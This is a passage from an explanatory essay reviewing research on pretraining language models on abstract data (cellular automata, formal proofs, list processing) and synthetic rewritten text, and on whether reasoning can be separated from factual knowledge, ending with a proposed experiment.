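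Two other groups used richer data. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, include two of the researchers behind the reward proposal. Their data come from a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and its neighbours'. The rule is a small neural network with random weights, and every sequence has a new one, so the model can't memorise it. It has to infer the rule from the first few grids to predict the next. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used formal proofs. (This is Jo-Ku Cheng of Sheffield, not the Cheng who worked on Engram.)

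| | Jiang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract data | Sorting, merging and removing duplicates from lists | Cellular automata | Formal proofs |
| Amount, in tokens | 2 to 10 million in the main tests | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Ordinary data afterwards, in tokens | 0.7 to 10.5 billion | 4 to 98 billion | About 100 billion |
| Largest model | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 254 million parameters |
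| Main gain | Same loss with 14 to 45% less ordinary data | Perplexity 4 to 6% lower | 87.4% instead of 77.3% on 17 elementary tasks |

Jiang and colleagues needed strikingly little abstract data. With 2.1 million tokens of list processing, a model reached the same loss using only 55% of the usual amount of web text, or 67% of the usual code. With somewhat more list processing, it needed 86% of the usual mathematics. When the researchers shuffled the abstract sequences, keeping the same symbols but destroying their order, the benefit disappeared in their small test models. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they scrambled the trained weights within each layer. The models had therefore learned something from the structure of the data, and hadn't merely started with weights of a convenient size.

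Lee and colleagues found that a model trained first on 164 million tokens of cellular automata data later predicted web text about 5% better than one trained first on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They suggest that a model mostly learns shallow patterns early in its training on text, such as which words tend to follow each other, whereas each automaton requires it to find a rule and apply it consistently.

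The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. After fine-tuning on school word problems from GSM8K, the 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 37.9% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% for the same model without automata. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, the figures for four attempts were 36.5% and 25.9%. One code-writing test showed no statistically significant difference. Lee and colleagues call the improvements modest.

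The models may have learned separate skills instead of a general ability to reason. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Jiang and colleagues report that pretraining small models on data from a cellular automaton raised accuracy on one form of addition from 76% to 91% but didn't help at all with finding an item in a list. Pretraining on removing duplicates improved sorting but cut accuracy on the same addition task to 45%. The researchers got good results on all the tasks only by combining the attention layers of one model with the feed-forward layers of another. The paper leaves open why a particular kind of data should help a particular skill.

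The two groups also disagree about which layers hold the useful learning. Lee and colleagues found that attention layers carried most of the benefit, and that keeping the feed-forward layers from the first stage made a model worse at predicting web text. Jiang and colleagues found that, for ordinary language, the feed-forward layers helped more than attention. These results don't support a neat division between reasoning in the attention layers and facts in the feed-forward layers, so they don't show an engineer which part of a pure reasoner to keep small.

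### What a formal proof can and can't teach

Cheng and colleagues' proofs come closer to what people usually mean by reasoning. A program picks a conclusion and works backwards, choosing from 247 rules of logic, until it has premises that imply the conclusion. The example below is one of theirs with one step added. The arrow means "if … then" and ∨ means "or".

- Premises: E; E → (G ∨ F); G → Q; F → P
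- Goal: Q ∨ P
- First step: G ∨ F, because E is true and E implies it
- Second step: Q ∨ P, because G leads to Q, F leads to P, and at least one of G and F is true

The model is given the premises, the goal and any steps so far, and must write the next step. To do this reliably, it must find the premises that fit together, keep track of what it has already derived, and choose a step that leads towards the goal. The program also produces copies of each proof with different letters, so memorising that Q tends to follow G does not help.

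Suppose someone writes: "Dad's either on a blood thinner or he's got an ulcer, I forget which. Can he have Nurofen for his knee?" The logic is the same. If he takes a blood thinner, Nurofen could make him bleed. If he has an ulcer, it could make the ulcer worse. One or the other is true, so he shouldn't take it without asking a doctor or pharmacist. A model trained only on proofs could do the last step if someone gave it the premises as letters.

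The model could not translate the message into the letters. It could find by searching that Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, and what ibuprofen does to people with ulcers. But it would already need to have learned that being "on" a blood thinner means taking it, that "can he" means "is it safe for him to", and that the knee presumably hurts. It would need the same sort of knowledge to understand the search results.

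Proofs of this kind also teach a model that an extra premise never cancels a conclusion, which is true in formal logic but often fails outside mathematics. In formal logic, if "he has a sore knee" implies "he can take ibuprofen", it still does after someone adds "he takes warfarin". In ordinary reasoning, the warfarin overturns the conclusion, and noticing this requires knowing what usually holds and what counts as an exception. Artificial tasks could include rules with exceptions, but the model would still have to learn which exceptions apply in the real world, such as the one for warfarin.

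Cheng and colleagues tested a more modest claim, that practice on proofs helps a model learn language afterwards. Their 17 elementary tasks included manipulating strings, producing the correct form of a word, and simple reading comprehension. The model that began with proofs averaged 80% on these tasks after training on 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the ordinary model needed. Its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 1% better, and its score on a standard grammar test hardly differed.

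They also compared proofs with other abstract data under the same conditions. A model trained first on bracket languages averaged 80.3% on the elementary tasks, against 77.3% for the ordinary model. One trained first on list processing, which is much like Jiang and colleagues' data, averaged 76.8%. List processing had given a large advantage in short training runs, but on this measure the advantage was gone after 100 billion tokens of text.

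The result for proofs deserves some caution too. Cheng and colleagues trained each kind of model only once at full length, so part of the 10-point gap could be due to chance. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model with abstract training reached 80%, which may have excluded tasks where that training didn't help. And they didn't test reasoning in ordinary language.

They also removed the least important weights from each finished model. With a third of its weights gone, the model that began with proofs did about as well as the ordinary model with all its weights. When 40% were removed, its score fell by 14% of its original value, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. If this holds for larger models, early practice on logic might make a core like Karpathy's easier to shrink, even if it doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

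In the main tests, abstract data made up at most about 4% of the training. The rest was ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the text contained the usual facts. Jiang and colleagues report their largest saving when they kept only the feed-forward layers from the first stage, but even then the model needed 42% of the usual text. Lee and colleagues describe their work as an early prototype of a more ambitious approach, in which a model would do all its pretraining on synthetic data and then learn what words mean from a small, carefully chosen collection of text.

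### Synthetic text about real subjects

Some developers avoid the problem of language by generating text with the reasoning written out in words. One example is SYNTH, a training set that the French company Pleias built from Wikipedia articles. A model that learns to reason from SYNTH is therefore also trained on text about real people, places and events. Such data can contain fewer and better-chosen facts, which is what Karpathy wants from a basic curriculum, but they don't test whether a model could learn to reason without any facts.

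Saponati (2026), in *building a cognitive core 1*, reports a smaller project with Karpathy's idea explicitly in mind. He had a language model with 0.8 billion parameters rewrite a collection of mathematical documents in three ways. One version added explicit reasoning steps, another explained the material from first principles, and the third rephrased it so that a small model could learn it more easily. He then trained new models of the same size on either the original or the rewritten documents.

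All three rewritten versions worked better than the original. On GSM8K, models trained on them matched the final score of the model trained on the original after roughly a third to a sixth of the training tokens. On a set of 500 competition problems, they needed about 40% as many tokens. Saponati checked whether the models had only learned to lay out their answers correctly, and found that most of the additional problems they solved were ones the original model got wrong under any marking scheme.

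Mathematical documents contain relatively few facts about the world, so this result gives some support to the idea that a small model can learn to reason from narrow training data. But the model that rewrote the documents had ordinary pretraining, and some of its knowledge may have passed into the new text. Saponati leaves open how much of the gain comes from this hidden distillation and how much from clearer writing. The saving in tokens also excludes the computation used to rewrite the documents.

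### Is understanding a question already knowledge?

Han and colleagues illustrate the main objection to their own proposal with an unfinished sentence: "The coffee was unbearably hot, so he poured it into a …" Most people would choose "porcelain cup" over "metal cup". They might be remembering what people usually drink coffee from, or working out that a metal cup would burn his hand. If nobody can tell which, it is hard to say what it would mean to separate knowledge from reasoning.

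They answer that a system may store conclusions it needs often, as long as it can also reason without relying on them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who works out the answer from scratch still has to know that metal conducts heat well, that people hold cups in their hands, and that burns hurt, none of which the sentence mentions. Looking up each fact would also be absurd, because a model that didn't know people hold cups would have no reason to search for how well metal conducts heat.

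A pure reasoner would therefore have to hold common sense as well as logic. The few million items of common sense that Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind would fit easily in a core of the size Karpathy imagines, but they are hard to learn. People seldom write down that cups are for holding, because everyone knows it. A model learns such things indirectly, from a huge number of sentences about particular people drinking cups of coffee, and many of those sentences also contain facts that a pure reasoner is supposed to do without.

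An optimist could reply that invented facts would work as well as the real ones in those sentences. A model can learn that cups hold coffee from a story about an invented person in an invented town. Gu and colleagues used invented facts in their pages about Caleb Ardent and the University of Metrovale, though to test models rather than train them. Zhao and colleagues had their models read birth dates without training them to predict the dates. Either method could remove most facts about named things but keep the meanings of ordinary words. Neither would remove general facts, such as how hot coffee is, and it isn't obvious that anyone should want to.

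### The missing experiment

The parts of Han and colleagues' proposal have mostly been tested separately. Their Go program learned from reward alone, but it never had to learn a language. Lee, Jiang, Cheng and their colleagues trained models on abstract data and then on language, but they used next-token prediction in both stages, and the second-stage text was full of facts. Zhao and colleagues kept facts out of the weights, but their models were too small to reason well and had no earlier training in reasoning.

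Nobody in these studies trained a model from the beginning by reward on artificial tasks, taught it language from text with the specific facts removed, and then asked it to reason about real subjects with the facts in the prompt. A fair test would compare this model with two others. One would have the same size and the same amount of computation but learn from ordinary text. The other would skip the artificial tasks and start with the text without facts, to show whether the early training helped. All three would also answer closed-book questions, so that the researchers could check how many facts each had memorised.

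If the first model reasoned as well as the second, memorised facts about particular things would be unnecessary even during training, which is more than Karpathy claims. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have needed the facts, had too little text to learn the language properly, or spent its early training on the wrong tasks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tasks is an open question, and that artificial tasks could leave out kinds of reasoning that ordinary language requires.
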